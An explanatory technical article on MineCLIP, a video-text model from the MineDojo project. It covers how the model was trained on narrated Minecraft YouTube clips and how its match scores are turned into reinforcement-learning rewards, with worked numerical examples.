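# MineCLIP: Rewarding Minecraft Agents by Matching Video to Text

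## Why a Minecraft agent needs a learned reward

MineCLIP is a neural network that scores how well a short clip of the video game Minecraft matches an English sentence. Researchers from NVIDIA, Caltech, Stanford, Columbia, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Texas at Austin released it in 2022 as part of MineDojo, a platform for research on programs that play Minecraft. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the score in *MINEDOJO* as a reward for such a program, so that it could practise tasks like "shear a sheep" or "dig a hole" without anyone writing step-by-step scoring rules for each. MineDojo also includes a simulator, more than 3,000 tasks, and a collection of Minecraft videos, wiki pages and forum posts from the web. The paper appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2022, a large annual machine learning conference.

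### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At every time step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. One attempt at the task, from the starting position to success, failure or a time limit, makes an episode. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

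$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ sets how fast a reward loses value with delay. Fan and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps ahead keeps about 0.004%.

They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between recording play with the current policy and updating the policy from those recordings. For each recorded action, it estimates the advantage, meaning how much better things went after that action than the agent could have expected from that situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Too large an update on one batch of experience can ruin a working policy,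 so once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective that PPO maximizes. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with that band. The average without any such limit was −0.39, largely because one task went very badly.

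PPO learns only from differences in reward between actions the agent has tried. If every episode so far has earned zero, no action looks better than any other, and PPO has no basis for improving the policy. Learning therefore depends heavily on how often the agent receives a reward.

Take the MineDojo task "milk a cow". The agent starts with an empty bucket, and there are cows, sheep and pigs nearby. A sparse reward for this task pays 200 points when the agent collects milk and nothing at any other time. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so before it sees a single point it has to turn to the cow, walk up to it and use the bucket on it, all by luck. A dense reward pays at many steps along the way. The one that Fan and colleagues wrote by hand for this task is

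$$r_t = 10 \cdot \max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\ 0) + 200 \cdot [\text{milk collected}]$$

where $d_t$ is the shortest distance to the cow that the agent has reached so far in the episode, and the bracket equals 1 when the agent has collected the milk and 0 otherwise. The agent earns points whenever it comes closer than it has been before. Walking away and coming back earns nothing, so it cannot pile up points by pacing to and fro.

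Agents trained with the dense reward milked the cow in 62.8% of test episodes, compared with 0.0% for agents trained on the sparse reward alone. The 62.8% is an average over three training runs, which differed so much (±40.1 points) that it is only a rough guide.

Hand-written rewards have drawbacks, however. The formula above needs the distance to the cow, which Fan and colleagues took from a simulated lidar sensor that reads the true contents of the game world, which no human player can see. Someone also has to work out the details of the reward for each task. A cow runs away when attacked, so for "hunt a cow" they wrote a different reward that gives 5 points for each valid hit and resets the shortest distance after every hit, to keep the agent chasing.

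### What makes Minecraft difficult

Minecraft is a world of blocks that players can dig up, carry off and build with. Many video games have a score that can serve as a reward. Fan and colleagues point out that Minecraft has no particular quantity to maximise and no fixed story to follow, so researchers who want a reward must supply their own.

The world is also very large and different each time. The game generates it by algorithm from cubes one metre wide, with plains, jungles, deserts, swamps, caves and oceans. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes the game as having a virtually infinite number of levels. An agent that starts each episode in a fresh world cannot memorise a route to the nearest cow. The agent sees the world in first person, so it cannot see what is behind it or behind a hill. In MineRL, a series of research competitions built on Minecraft,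 the image was only 64 by 64 pixels.

The tasks are also long. The MineRL organisers asked for a single diamond, starting from an empty inventory. To mine one, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, a wooden pickaxe and, before any of these, logs. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019) judged it practically impossible for an agent to find a diamond by naive random exploration. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) named sparse rewards and long time horizons as the two crucial challenges. One later version of the task, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), allows 36,000 steps per episode, or half an hour of play at 20 steps a second.

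Rewards for intermediate items help, but they leave long gaps between rewards. The MineRL scheme gives rewards for 12 milestones, from the log to the diamond. After making the iron pickaxe, human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond, according to *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), which describes an agent that learned from Minecraft videos. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted value of a reward that far away is almost zero.

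The same work gives an example of how milestone rewards can mislead an agent. After the agent makes a wooden pickaxe, the next reward is for cobblestone, and the fastest way to get it is to dig straight down, leaving the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a crafting table again for the next item, a stone pickaxe, so learning the fastest way to cobblestone makes that step harder. Someone designing a dense reward has to foresee such problems.

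### The MineDojo simulator and its tasks

MineDojo extends the MineRL code and raises the number of tasks from a handful to thousands. It groups them by whether a computer can check the result.

For a programmatic task it can. Each one has a goal in English, a starting situation (terrain, weather, inventory) and a success test, a function that reads the internal state of the game and returns 1 or 0. MineDojo has 1,581 of these, in four categories:

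- Survival: staying alive, either from scratch or with a sword and some food to begin with.
- Harvest: obtaining materials and goods such as milk, wool, pumpkins, iron or obsidian.
- Tech tree: making and using tools and armour of rising quality, from wood through stone and iron to diamond.
- Combat: fighting monsters and other creatures.

Fan and colleagues generated the goals from templates by combining targets with starting inventories and world conditions, so the same goal appears at several levels of difficulty. Harvesting wool is fairly easy with shears in hand and a sheep nearby, but much harder if the agent must first find iron, make the shears and search for a sheep. The diamond task from the MineRL competition is one of the goals. A "playthrough" task, in a separate category, is to defeat the Ender dragon from a bare-handed start, which they expect to take hundreds of thousands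 of steps.

The 1,560 creative tasks have no coded success test. The team wrote 216 of them, including "Build a haunted house with zombie inside", took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-3 propose the remaining 302. The creative tasks include some that sound easy for a program to check, such as "Find an ocean". That task is in this group because the simulator does not hold the exact location of oceans in a randomly generated world, and scanning the whole world for one would take too much computation.

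The agent itself gets more than a picture. MineDojo's *Observation Space*, part of the project's documentation, names nine kinds of observation:

- the first-person image
- the agent's equipment
- its inventory
- recent changes to the inventory
- the 3 × 3 × 3 block of space around it
- its health, food and similar statistics
- its position and surroundings
- whether a crafting table or furnace is near
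- the source of any damage

The image includes the player's hand and the on-screen status display, which the developers left in so that the frames would look more like YouTube footage.

At each step the agent can move, turn its view and carry out one functional action. MineDojo's *Action Space* lists seven functional actions: use, drop, attack, craft, equip, place and destroy. Several need an argument, such as the inventory slot that holds the item to place. "Craft" takes one of 244 items as its argument and executes the whole recipe in one step, whereas a human player would open a menu and lay out the ingredients on a grid. The same action also covers smelting in a furnace. The agent must already have the ingredients, and a mask in its observations shows which items it can currently make. It therefore doesn't have to learn to lay out ingredients in a menu, but it still has to learn to gather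 them and to do the steps in the right order.

Writing dense rewards by hand takes too much work for a suite of this size, so Fan and colleagues supply them for only a small subset of the programmatic tasks. The other programmatic tasks have only a sparse reward from the success test, and the creative tasks have no success test.

### From matching pictures with captions to a reward

The proposed solution, MineCLIP, borrows from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues developed at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Earlier image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories, and each new category required new labelled examples. CLIP instead learned to predict which caption goes with which image, using 400 million image-text pairs that OpenAI gathered from the internet (*Few-Shot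 Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning*, 2025).

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each is a network that turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. Both produce vectors with the same number of entries, so images and sentences become points in one shared space. The model scales every vector to length 1. The similarity of an image and a sentence is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

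Training works on a batch of N image-text pairs at a time. The model compares every image with every text, which gives N matched combinations and N² − N mismatched ones. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image i and $v_j$ for that of text j. In the notation of *DiffCLIP* (2025), the entries of the comparison table are $S_{ij} = u_i^\top v_j / \tau$, where τ, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies differences between similarities. For image i the model gives its own caption the share

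$$p_i = \frac{\exp(S_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(S_{ij})}$$

and the training loss is the average of $-\log p_i$ over the batch. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from each text to all the images, and CLIP averages the two losses. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with each of two others, and τ is 0.05. The right caption then gets about 79% of the total. Training nudges both encoders to raise that share, which pulls matched pairs together in the shared space and pushes mismatched pairs apart.

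This is useful for rewards because the text side accepts any sentence, so nobody has to define "milk a cow" as a category beforehand. Fan and colleagues built MineCLIP the same way, but used short video clips instead of single images and trained it on narrated YouTube videos of Minecraft. Those videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so an agent cannot directly copy the actions, but a model can still learn what an activity looks like and how people talk about it.

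MineCLIP takes a goal sentence G and a video clip V and returns a number that is meant to be high if the clip shows the behaviour in the sentence and low if it does not. While the agent trains, the clip consists of the latest 16 frames from its point of view. MineCLIP compares the clip with the goal at every step, and PPO receives a reward computed from the match. This reward is dense, needs no lidar or separate formula for each task, and can serve as the only reward for creative tasks.

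It is less clear whether MineCLIP's score can replace the hand-written formula for the cow, which rewards each new step towards the animal. MineCLIP is trained only to match sentences with clips, and nothing in the loss requires the score to rise steadily as a player crosses a field with a bucket. If the score does rise on the way to the goal, PPO can use the increases to improve the agent. If it stays flat until the milking starts, the reward is sparse again, and if it is already high when a cow first comes into view, the agent may have little incentive to go any closer.

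## Training MineCLIP on YouTube videos and their transcripts

MineCLIP's training data largely determines whether its score rises as a player gets closer to a cow. Fan and colleagues used the transcript of each YouTube video as a description of what is on the screen, rather than labelling the videos by hand.

### Collecting the videos

The YouTube collection has more than 730,000 videos, with 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of English transcript. The videos average about 24 minutes each, with a little over two words per second. HowTo100M, an earlier collection of narrated how-to videos, has about 15 years of footage.

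YouTube's search interface limits how many results it returns, so the team searched for channels first, with phrases such as "Minecraft Guide" and "Minecraft Walkthrough", and then listed every video on each channel. Many of these were about something else, since a gaming news channel covers many games. The team kept only videos that the uploader had filed under Minecraft and gave preference to those with an English transcript. The transcript could come from the uploader, from YouTube's speech recognition or from its machine translation. They then removed videos with any of these features:

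- fewer than 100 views
- a length under one minute
- a picture taller than it is wide
- an age restriction
- a title or description that Detoxify, a classifier for abusive language, rated more than 50% likely to be toxic in any category

None of these filters checks whether the speaker is talking about what is on the screen, so they would pass a video of someone mining stone for twenty minutes while chatting about their holiday.

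### Cutting out clips and text

MineCLIP needs short clips, each with a matching piece of text. To get them, Fan and colleagues adapted a procedure from Xu, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *VideoCLIP*, a video-text model trained on HowTo100M. It has five steps:

1. Make a list of keywords for the creatures, blocks and items in the game.
2. Search the transcripts for these keywords and take 640,000 matching segments.
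3. Extend each segment by a random amount, to between 16 and 77 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 77 is the most that CLIP's text encoder accepts.
4. Pick a random moment between the start and end of the matched segment as the centre of the video clip.
5. Extend the clip around that moment by a random amount, to between 8 and 16 seconds.

The procedure starts from the text because a clip chosen at random may have no speech near it. The random centre and length address possible delays between speech and action. Xu and colleagues argue that people seldom talk and act at the same moment. Their example is a cook who says "I am going to show you how to cook fried rice" while standing in front of the camera, before the rice appears in the wok. If the video were cut exactly where the sentence starts and ends, the sentence would be paired with a clip of a person talking, and the clip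 of the rice might even be treated as a wrong match for it. A longer clip that only has to overlap with the sentence has a better chance of including the rice. Xu and colleagues use clips of up to about 32 seconds, twice the maximum for MineCLIP.

The text can still cover more time than the clip. At two words per second, a 50-word passage takes 25 seconds to say, so part of it may refer to events before or after the clip.

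The 640,000 clips add up to 119 days at most, which is about 1% of the footage collected.

### The network

Like CLIP, MineCLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, but its image encoder has to turn 16 video frames into a single vector, which it does in three stages.

The first stage is CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, which processes each frame separately. It cuts the frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each vector using information from the others. The output is one vector of 512 numbers per frame. MineCLIP's frames are 160 pixels high and 256 wide, which gives a 10 × 16 grid of 160 squares, whereas CLIP's usual 224 × 224 pictures give a 14 × 14 grid of 196. CLIP has a learned vector for each position in its grid, so Fan and colleagues interpolated between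 these vectors to fit the 10 × 16 grid.

A combiner then turns the 16 frame vectors into one, and this is where the two variants of MineCLIP differ. MineCLIP[avg] takes the plain average:

$$\bar f = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the vector for frame k. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so MineCLIP[avg] gives a clip exactly the same score as the same 16 frames shuffled. A player who walks towards a cow and one who backs away from it along the same path look identical to it. The same goes for placing a row of blocks and removing them again in the reverse order. MineCLIP[attn] instead passes the 16 vectors through a small transformer with two layers, which can take account of how the picture changes from frame to frame. It is slower, but Fan and colleagues found that it generally gave a better reward.

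The last stage consists of two adapter layers, each of which adds a learned correction to the vector it receives. The corrections are close to zero at the start of training, so the vector initially passes through almost unchanged.

On the text side, MineCLIP uses CLIP's text encoder as it stands, a 12-layer transformer that also produces a vector of 512 numbers.

Fan and colleagues started both encoders from OpenAI's published weights and trained only the last two layers of each. OpenAI had trained those weights on more than 600 times as many pairs as the Minecraft set contains. MineCLIP could therefore already recognize edges, textures and English words, and had to learn from YouTube what they represent in Minecraft, where a cow is a stack of boxes with a blotchy pattern.

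The division into stages also saves computation while an agent trains. Two successive clips share 15 of their 16 frames, and the image encoder processes each frame separately, so the program can store the 15 old frame vectors and compute only the new one before running the much smaller combiner. A network that mixed the frames from the first layer would have to process all 16 again at every step. The text encoder needs to run only once per task because the goal sentence doesn't change. The agent's policy uses the same image encoder to process its view of the game.

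### The loss, worked on three pairs

MineCLIP's training loss, InfoNCE, is the same two-way comparison as CLIP's, with video clips in place of images. Write $c_i$ for the vector of clip i, $t_j$ for the vector of transcript j and τ for the temperature. In the form that Xu and colleagues use, the loss for a batch of N pairs is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(c_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(c_i\cdot t_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(c_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(c_j\cdot t_i/\tau)}\right]$$

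In the first fraction, clip i chooses among all the transcripts. In the second, transcript i chooses among all the clips.

Here is an example with three pairs. All the numbers are invented, and τ is 0.1. In the first clip a player milks a cow and talks about milk. In the second a player shears a sheep and talks about wool. In the third a player walks past a cow while explaining where to find diamonds. Suppose the cosines between clips and transcripts are as follows:

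| | Milk transcript | Wool transcript | Diamond transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1: milking a cow | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Clip 2: shearing a sheep | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Clip 3: walking past a cow | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

For clip 1, dividing the cosines by 0.1 gives 3.5, 2.0 and 1.0. The exponentials of these are 33.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 43.2. The clip's own transcript therefore gets 33.1 / 43.2, or 77%, and adds −log 0.77 ≈ 0.27 to the loss. In the other direction, the milk transcript has to choose among the three clips. The exponentials down its column are 33.1, 7.4 and 20.1, so clip 1 gets only 55%, because clip 3 also has a cow in it. That adds another 0.60. The same calculation for all three pairs gives:

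| Pair | Share of the right transcript | Share of the right clip | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (milk) | 77% | 55% | 0.87 |
| 2 (wool) | 67% | 63% | 0.87 |
| 3 (diamonds) | 15% | 45% | 2.66 |

The total is about 4.4. If every share were one third, as with blind guessing, it would be 6.6.

The third pair, in which the speech is unrelated to the picture, accounts for 60% of the loss. The size of each adjustment depends on how far a share is from its target, which is 1 for the right partner and 0 for the others. For clip 3, the milk transcript's share is 69%, so training wrongly pushes the two apart, even though there is a cow on the screen. One such pair does little harm among hundreds of thousands. Remarks about diamonds, holidays and subscriptions occur over many different pictures, so their adjustments point in many different directions, whereas talk of cows repeatedly occurs with cows in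 view. The model can still learn the association, but mismatched pairs make learning slower and less precise.

### The training run

Fan and colleagues made two passes through the 640,000 pairs on one machine with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs. They took 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip and cropped them at random, using the same crop for all 16 so that the picture did not jump about. Each GPU handled 64 pairs at a time, so each update used 512 pairs and the two passes took about 2,500 updates. The learning rate rose over the first 500 updates and then fell gradually. It was half as high for the layers taken from CLIP as for the new ones, so that training would change the pretrained layers more gently.

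The finished model has 150 million parameters. That is small for a modern network, but running it at every step still takes far more computation than a hand-written formula.

### What a transcript can teach

Some of the noise in the data comes from the transcripts. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, examined the same YouTube collection. They found that YouTube's automatic transcripts had overlapping blocks, no punctuation and many misheard words, especially in videos that were not in English. Even correctly transcribed words often didn't match what was on screen, because some passages were not about the game and others described something that happened earlier or later.

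The transcripts are only loosely connected to the video. Jiang and colleagues trained their own copy of MineCLIP on 640,000 clips drawn at random from the released data and tested it on 4,096 other clip-transcript pairs. Given a clip, the model ranked the right transcript first 11% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for random guessing. It had therefore learned a good deal, but for most clips it ranked another transcript higher, which is unsurprising because thousands of players say similar things about similar scenes.

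The transcripts also give MineCLIP little reason to score a clip higher when the player is closer to finishing a task, which matters when the score is used as a reward. The keyword search guarantees that every text names a creature, block or item, but not that the text contains a verb or that the player does anything with the object. Players rarely need to describe their progress in detail. Someone crossing a field might say "there's a cow, let's get some milk", and perhaps nothing more until the bucket is full. The same sentence then goes with clips of a distant cow, a near cow and a cow being milked.

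The loss doesn't make up for this. For each clip, the model has to pick the matching text over the others in the batch, of which there are at least 63 with 64 pairs per GPU. Most of those will be about other things, such as iron, villagers or lava, so recognising a cow in the clip is usually enough to pick the right text. Only a batch with several cow transcripts would force the model to look more closely at what the player is doing with the cow.

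Xu and colleagues made such batches on purpose. Before each pass through their data, they grouped similar videos and built each batch from one group, so that the wrong answers were close to the right one. Simpler training had given poor results, which they attributed to the model not learning fine-grained links between video and text. Fan and colleagues adopted the way of pairing clips with text, but the training procedure they describe does not include this grouping. Grouping might have helped MineCLIP tell milking a cow from hunting one, but it would probably have helped less with judging distance, since no transcript gives the distance to the cow.

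This suggests that MineCLIP should be good at detecting whether a cow is in view, less good at identifying what the player is doing to it, and poor at measuring how close the player is to finishing. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues observed that the official MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target is in view.

### Sixteen frames in training and in play

MineCLIP always receives 16 frames, but they cover very different lengths of time in training and in use. In training, they are spread evenly over a clip of 8 to 16 seconds, so consecutive frames are half a second to a second apart. While an agent plays, they are the 16 latest steps of the simulator. If MineDojo runs at 20 steps a second, like the diamond task in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 16 steps last 0.8 seconds. By this rough estimate, the reward would be based on a stretch of play 10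 to 20 times shorter than the training clips.

A player can shear a sheep in 0.8 seconds but takes much longer to cross a field to reach it. A training clip may show everything from the first sight of the sheep to the shearing, but in the agent's clip the sheep is barely larger in the last frame than in the first. The average of 16 nearly identical frames is nearly the same as any one of them, so MineCLIP[avg] in effect scores a still picture. The input to MineCLIP[attn] also contains little movement.

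The agent's footage can also be too jerky. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the agent could turn its view by up to 60 degrees in a single step, and it often did so early in training. They noted that such footage looks unlike the smooth play in YouTube videos and makes the reward much less reliable.

Keeping only every tenth or twentieth frame of a longer history would match the frame spacing used in training. But the reward would then depend on what the agent did up to 16 seconds earlier, which would make it harder for PPO to attribute the reward to the right action.

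### What the team released

The weights of both variants are public. MineDojo's code repository also has the model code for MineCLIP and the agent, under the permissive MIT licence, so other researchers can use the same reward without training anything.

The training data is only partly available. Fan and colleagues published the identifiers, titles, view counts and other metadata of all the YouTube videos, but withheld the video files and transcripts for legal reasons. MineDojo's documentation refers users to open-source tools for downloading these from YouTube, but the tools work only for videos that are still online.

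The repository also has a list of clips, sorted by keyword, with a video identifier and a start and end time for each. Jiang and colleagues put the list at 13.8 million clips. MineCLIP was trained on 640,000 of them, less than 5%. The MineCLIP team did not publish which clips it used, and training extends each clip and its text randomly, so other researchers can repeat the procedure but not the exact training run. Jiang and colleagues repeated it with a random sample of the same size. Agents trained on the resulting reward did slightly worse than with the official weights on all three tasks compared, although on two of them the gap was within the variation between runs.

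## Turning the match between video and text into a reward

The cosine between a clip and the goal sentence makes a poor reward on its own. The training loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding 0.1 to all of them would not change the loss, and training does not determine what value counts as a good match. Good matches can also score far below 1. Jiang and colleagues set the cut-off for a match at 0.295 when they used MineCLIP to locate animals and objects in a picture.

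Fan and colleagues therefore also compare the clip with negative prompts, which describe other tasks. The reward depends on how much better the clip matches the goal sentence than the negative prompts.

### From 16 frames to one number

The calculation resembles the comparison in training, except that the goal competes with the negative prompts instead of other transcripts. It has six steps:

1. Encode the agent's latest 16 frames as a clip vector $c$ of length 1.
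2. Encode the goal sentence G and the negative prompts as vectors $t_1, \dots, t_N$, also of length 1. N counts the goal as well as the negatives.
3. Multiply the clip vector with each prompt vector to get the cosines, $s_j = c \cdot t_j$.
4. Multiply every cosine by a scale α, which is 1 divided by the temperature τ.
5. Turn the scaled cosines into shares, as in the training loss. This operation is the softmax function, and the goal's share is the match probability:

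$$P = \frac{\exp(\alpha s_G)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\alpha s_j)}$$

6. Subtract the chance level 1/N, and replace a negative result with zero:

$$r = \max\left(P - \tfrac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

The exponentials are always positive, so the softmax turns any set of cosines into positive shares that add up to 1. The exponentials also turn differences between cosines into ratios between shares. If one prompt's cosine is 0.01 higher than another's and α is 100, its share is $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as large. If its cosine is 0.05 higher, its share is about 148 times as large.

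The scale therefore has a strong effect on the reward. CLIP adjusts it during training. The documentation of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, gives 2.6592 as the starting value of its logarithm, which means a scale of about 14.3. At that scale, a lead of 0.05 only doubles the share. The examples below assume a scale of 100, which gives the best match a much larger share.

The last step subtracts 1/N, the probability the goal would get if the clip matched all N prompts equally well. Fan and colleagues set the reward to zero when the goal's probability is below 1/N because they regard such estimates as highly uncertain. The reward lies between 0 and 1 − 1/N, so with four prompts it cannot exceed 0.75.

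### An example: shearing a sheep

Suppose the goal is "shear a sheep" and the negative prompts are "hunt a sheep", "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow". The agent is shearing a sheep, and the cosines, which are invented, are as follows:

| Prompt | Cosine | Times 100 | Exponential, relative to the goal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear a sheep (goal) | 0.28 | 28 | 1.000 | 69.6% |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.27 | 27 | 0.368 | 25.6% |
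| Milk a cow | 0.25 | 25 | 0.050 | 3.5% |
| Hunt a cow | 0.24 | 24 | 0.018 | 1.3% |

The fourth column shows the exponential of each scaled cosine after 28 is subtracted from it. The subtraction keeps the numbers small and doesn't change the shares. The exponentials add up to 1.436, so P is 1 / 1.436, or about 0.70. With four prompts the chance level is 0.25, so the reward for this step is about 0.45.

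If "hunt a sheep" is not on the list, the remaining exponentials add up to only 1.068. P rises to 0.94, the chance level rises to 0.33, and the reward is about 0.60, even though the agent has done the same thing in both cases.

The assumed scale matters even more. At a scale of 14.3, the same four cosines give a match probability of 0.32 and a reward of about 0.07, a sixth of the reward at a scale of 100.

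### Choosing the negative prompts

A higher reward for the right behaviour isn't necessarily a better reward. Take a second clip, in which the agent only looks at a sheep. Suppose it has a cosine of 0.26 with both sheep prompts and 0.22 with both cow prompts. The rewards for the two clips are then:

| Clip | With "hunt a sheep" on the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shearing a sheep | 0.45 | 0.60 |
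| Only looking at a sheep | 0.24 | 0.63 |

Without "hunt a sheep" as a negative prompt, the agent gets slightly more reward for looking at the sheep than for shearing it. The remaining negative prompts are all about cows, so the goal prompt is easily the best match whenever a sheep is on screen. With "hunt a sheep" included, the presence of a sheep is no longer enough to make the goal the best match, and the agent gets nearly twice as much reward for shearing as for looking. The most useful negative prompts are therefore those that involve the same object as the goal but a different action.

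Some negative prompts do harm. A paraphrase of the goal, such as "collect wool from a sheep", would match the shearing clip about as well as the goal does. If its cosine similarity to the clip is 0.28, adding it to the original four prompts cuts the reward for shearing from 0.45 to 0.21. "Walk up to a sheep" describes a step the agent must take to reach the goal, so it would lower the goal's probability just when the agent was making progress.

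Irrelevant prompts can also distort the reward. Suppose the list also contains 28 prompts about things like lava and villagers, each with a cosine of 0.20 with both clips. They take almost nothing from the goal's share, but they lower the chance level from 25% to 3%. The reward for shearing rises from 0.45 to 0.66 and the reward for looking rises from 0.24 to 0.44, so looking now earns 67% of the reward for shearing, up from 54%. Subtracting 1/N works as intended only if most of the N prompts match the clips well enough to take a substantial share from the goal.

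The goal and the negative prompts should also be worded consistently. Fan and colleagues used short goals such as "milk a cow", while Jiang and colleagues named the landscape and the tool, as in "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword". If only the goal mentions plains, a view of open grassland may match it better than the negative prompts even with no cow in sight. Giving every prompt the same ending would largely remove that advantage.

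Neither team published its complete list of negative prompts in its paper. For "shear a sheep", Fan and colleagues give the examples "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow", which are the other three tasks in the group they trained the same agent on. "Hunt a sheep" names the same animal with a different action, but none of the four prompts mentions the pigs that are also in the field.

Jiang and Lu, from the team behind the 0.295 cut-off, describe a more systematic way to choose prompts for comparison. They used MineCLIP to locate an object in the agent's view, which required a list of other objects to compare it with. They ranked words from YouTube subtitles with TF-IDF, a formula that favours words that are frequent in some texts but not in all of them, and took the top 100. They then removed filler words, verbs and irrelevant nouns, which left 71 words, including "creeper", "lava",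 "grass" and "sky". If the target is on the list, they remove it before making the comparison. Such a list covers most things that may appear on screen, but without verbs it can't distinguish shearing a sheep from hunting one, so a reward would still need action prompts for the target.

Scoring a few recorded clips before training is a practical way to check a list of prompts. For "shear a sheep", the clips could show empty grass, a cow, a distant sheep, a sheep close up and a sheep being sheared. If the rewards do not rise in roughly that order, the prompts can be changed in a few minutes, before a whole training run is wasted on them. Extra prompts add almost no computation, since each needs only one more dot product of two 512-number vectors per step.

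### DIRECT, DIRECT-Naive and DELTA

Fan and colleagues tried three ways of turning the match probability into a reward. Writing $P_t$ for the match probability at step t, they are:

- DIRECT: $r_t = \max(P_t - 1/N,\ 0)$
- DIRECT-Naive: $r_t = P_t$
- DELTA: $r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$

They compared all three on four animal tasks. The numbers are success rates in percent, with the variation between training runs:

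| Task | DIRECT | DIRECT-Naive | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 5.2 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 1.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

DIRECT did better on all four tasks. The result is clearest for "hunt a cow", where the gap is more than ten times the variation between runs. On the two sheep tasks, the agent learned little even with DIRECT.

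DIRECT-Naive did surprisingly badly, given that its reward differs from DIRECT's only by a constant when P is above the chance level. Fan and colleagues do not explain why subtracting that constant matters so much. If all episodes had the same length, adding a constant to every step would raise all returns equally and would not change which policy is best. But these episodes can end early, for instance when the agent kills any animal in the sheep-hunting task, so a constant reward per step rewards the agent for keeping the episode going.

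The four prompts from the shearing example show how large this reward is. We assume that the clip with a cow in view has a cosine of 0.27 with each of the two cow prompts and 0.22 with each of the two sheep prompts.

| What the agent sees | DIRECT-Naive | DIRECT |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep being sheared | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Sheep in view | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Empty grass, all prompts equal | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cow in view | 0.003 | 0 |

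With DIRECT-Naive, the agent receives a reward of 0.25 per step for looking at grass. A constant reward of w per step has a discounted sum of at most $w/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100w at Fan and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99. Staring at grass can therefore yield a discounted sum of up to 25, or about 22 if the episode stops after 200 steps, the limit that Jiang and colleagues set for milking and shearing. An agent that swings its sword at random may kill the wrong animal, end the episode and lose the remaining reward. With PPO, the agent could learn from this to leave the animals alone.

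This interpretation fits the zeros for hunting, but it can't be the whole explanation, since DIRECT also rewards the agent for keeping the right animal in view, and ending the episode stops that reward too. The constant may also have slowed training by making the value of each situation harder to estimate, or the cut-off at zero may have helped by removing noise. Running DIRECT-Naive with episodes of fixed length, and $P_t - 1/N$ without the cut-off, would separate these possibilities.

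DELTA has no such payment, since it gives nothing as long as the match probability stays the same. Fan and colleagues introduced it for targets that do not move, such as a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game world. They found that rewarding the probability itself could lead an agent to stare at the target without going any closer. Suppose an agent turns towards a portal, takes a few steps and then stops:

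| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| DIRECT | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| DELTA | – | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

With DIRECT, the agent gets 0.45 a step for as long as it stands there, whereas with DELTA it has to raise the probability further to earn more. DELTA doesn't need the constant 1/N, which would cancel in the subtraction.

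A cow is harder to stare at, because it wanders out of view and the agent has to follow it. Following it probably brings the agent close enough to use its bucket or sword by accident now and then. The cow's movement is also a likely reason for DELTA's poor results on the animal tasks. If the cow walks away or disappears behind a hill, the agent receives a negative reward whatever it did. The useful signal is also small. If P rises by 0.45 as the agent approaches over 45 steps, the average reward is 0.01 per step, which a camera jerk that changes P by 0.02 can hide.

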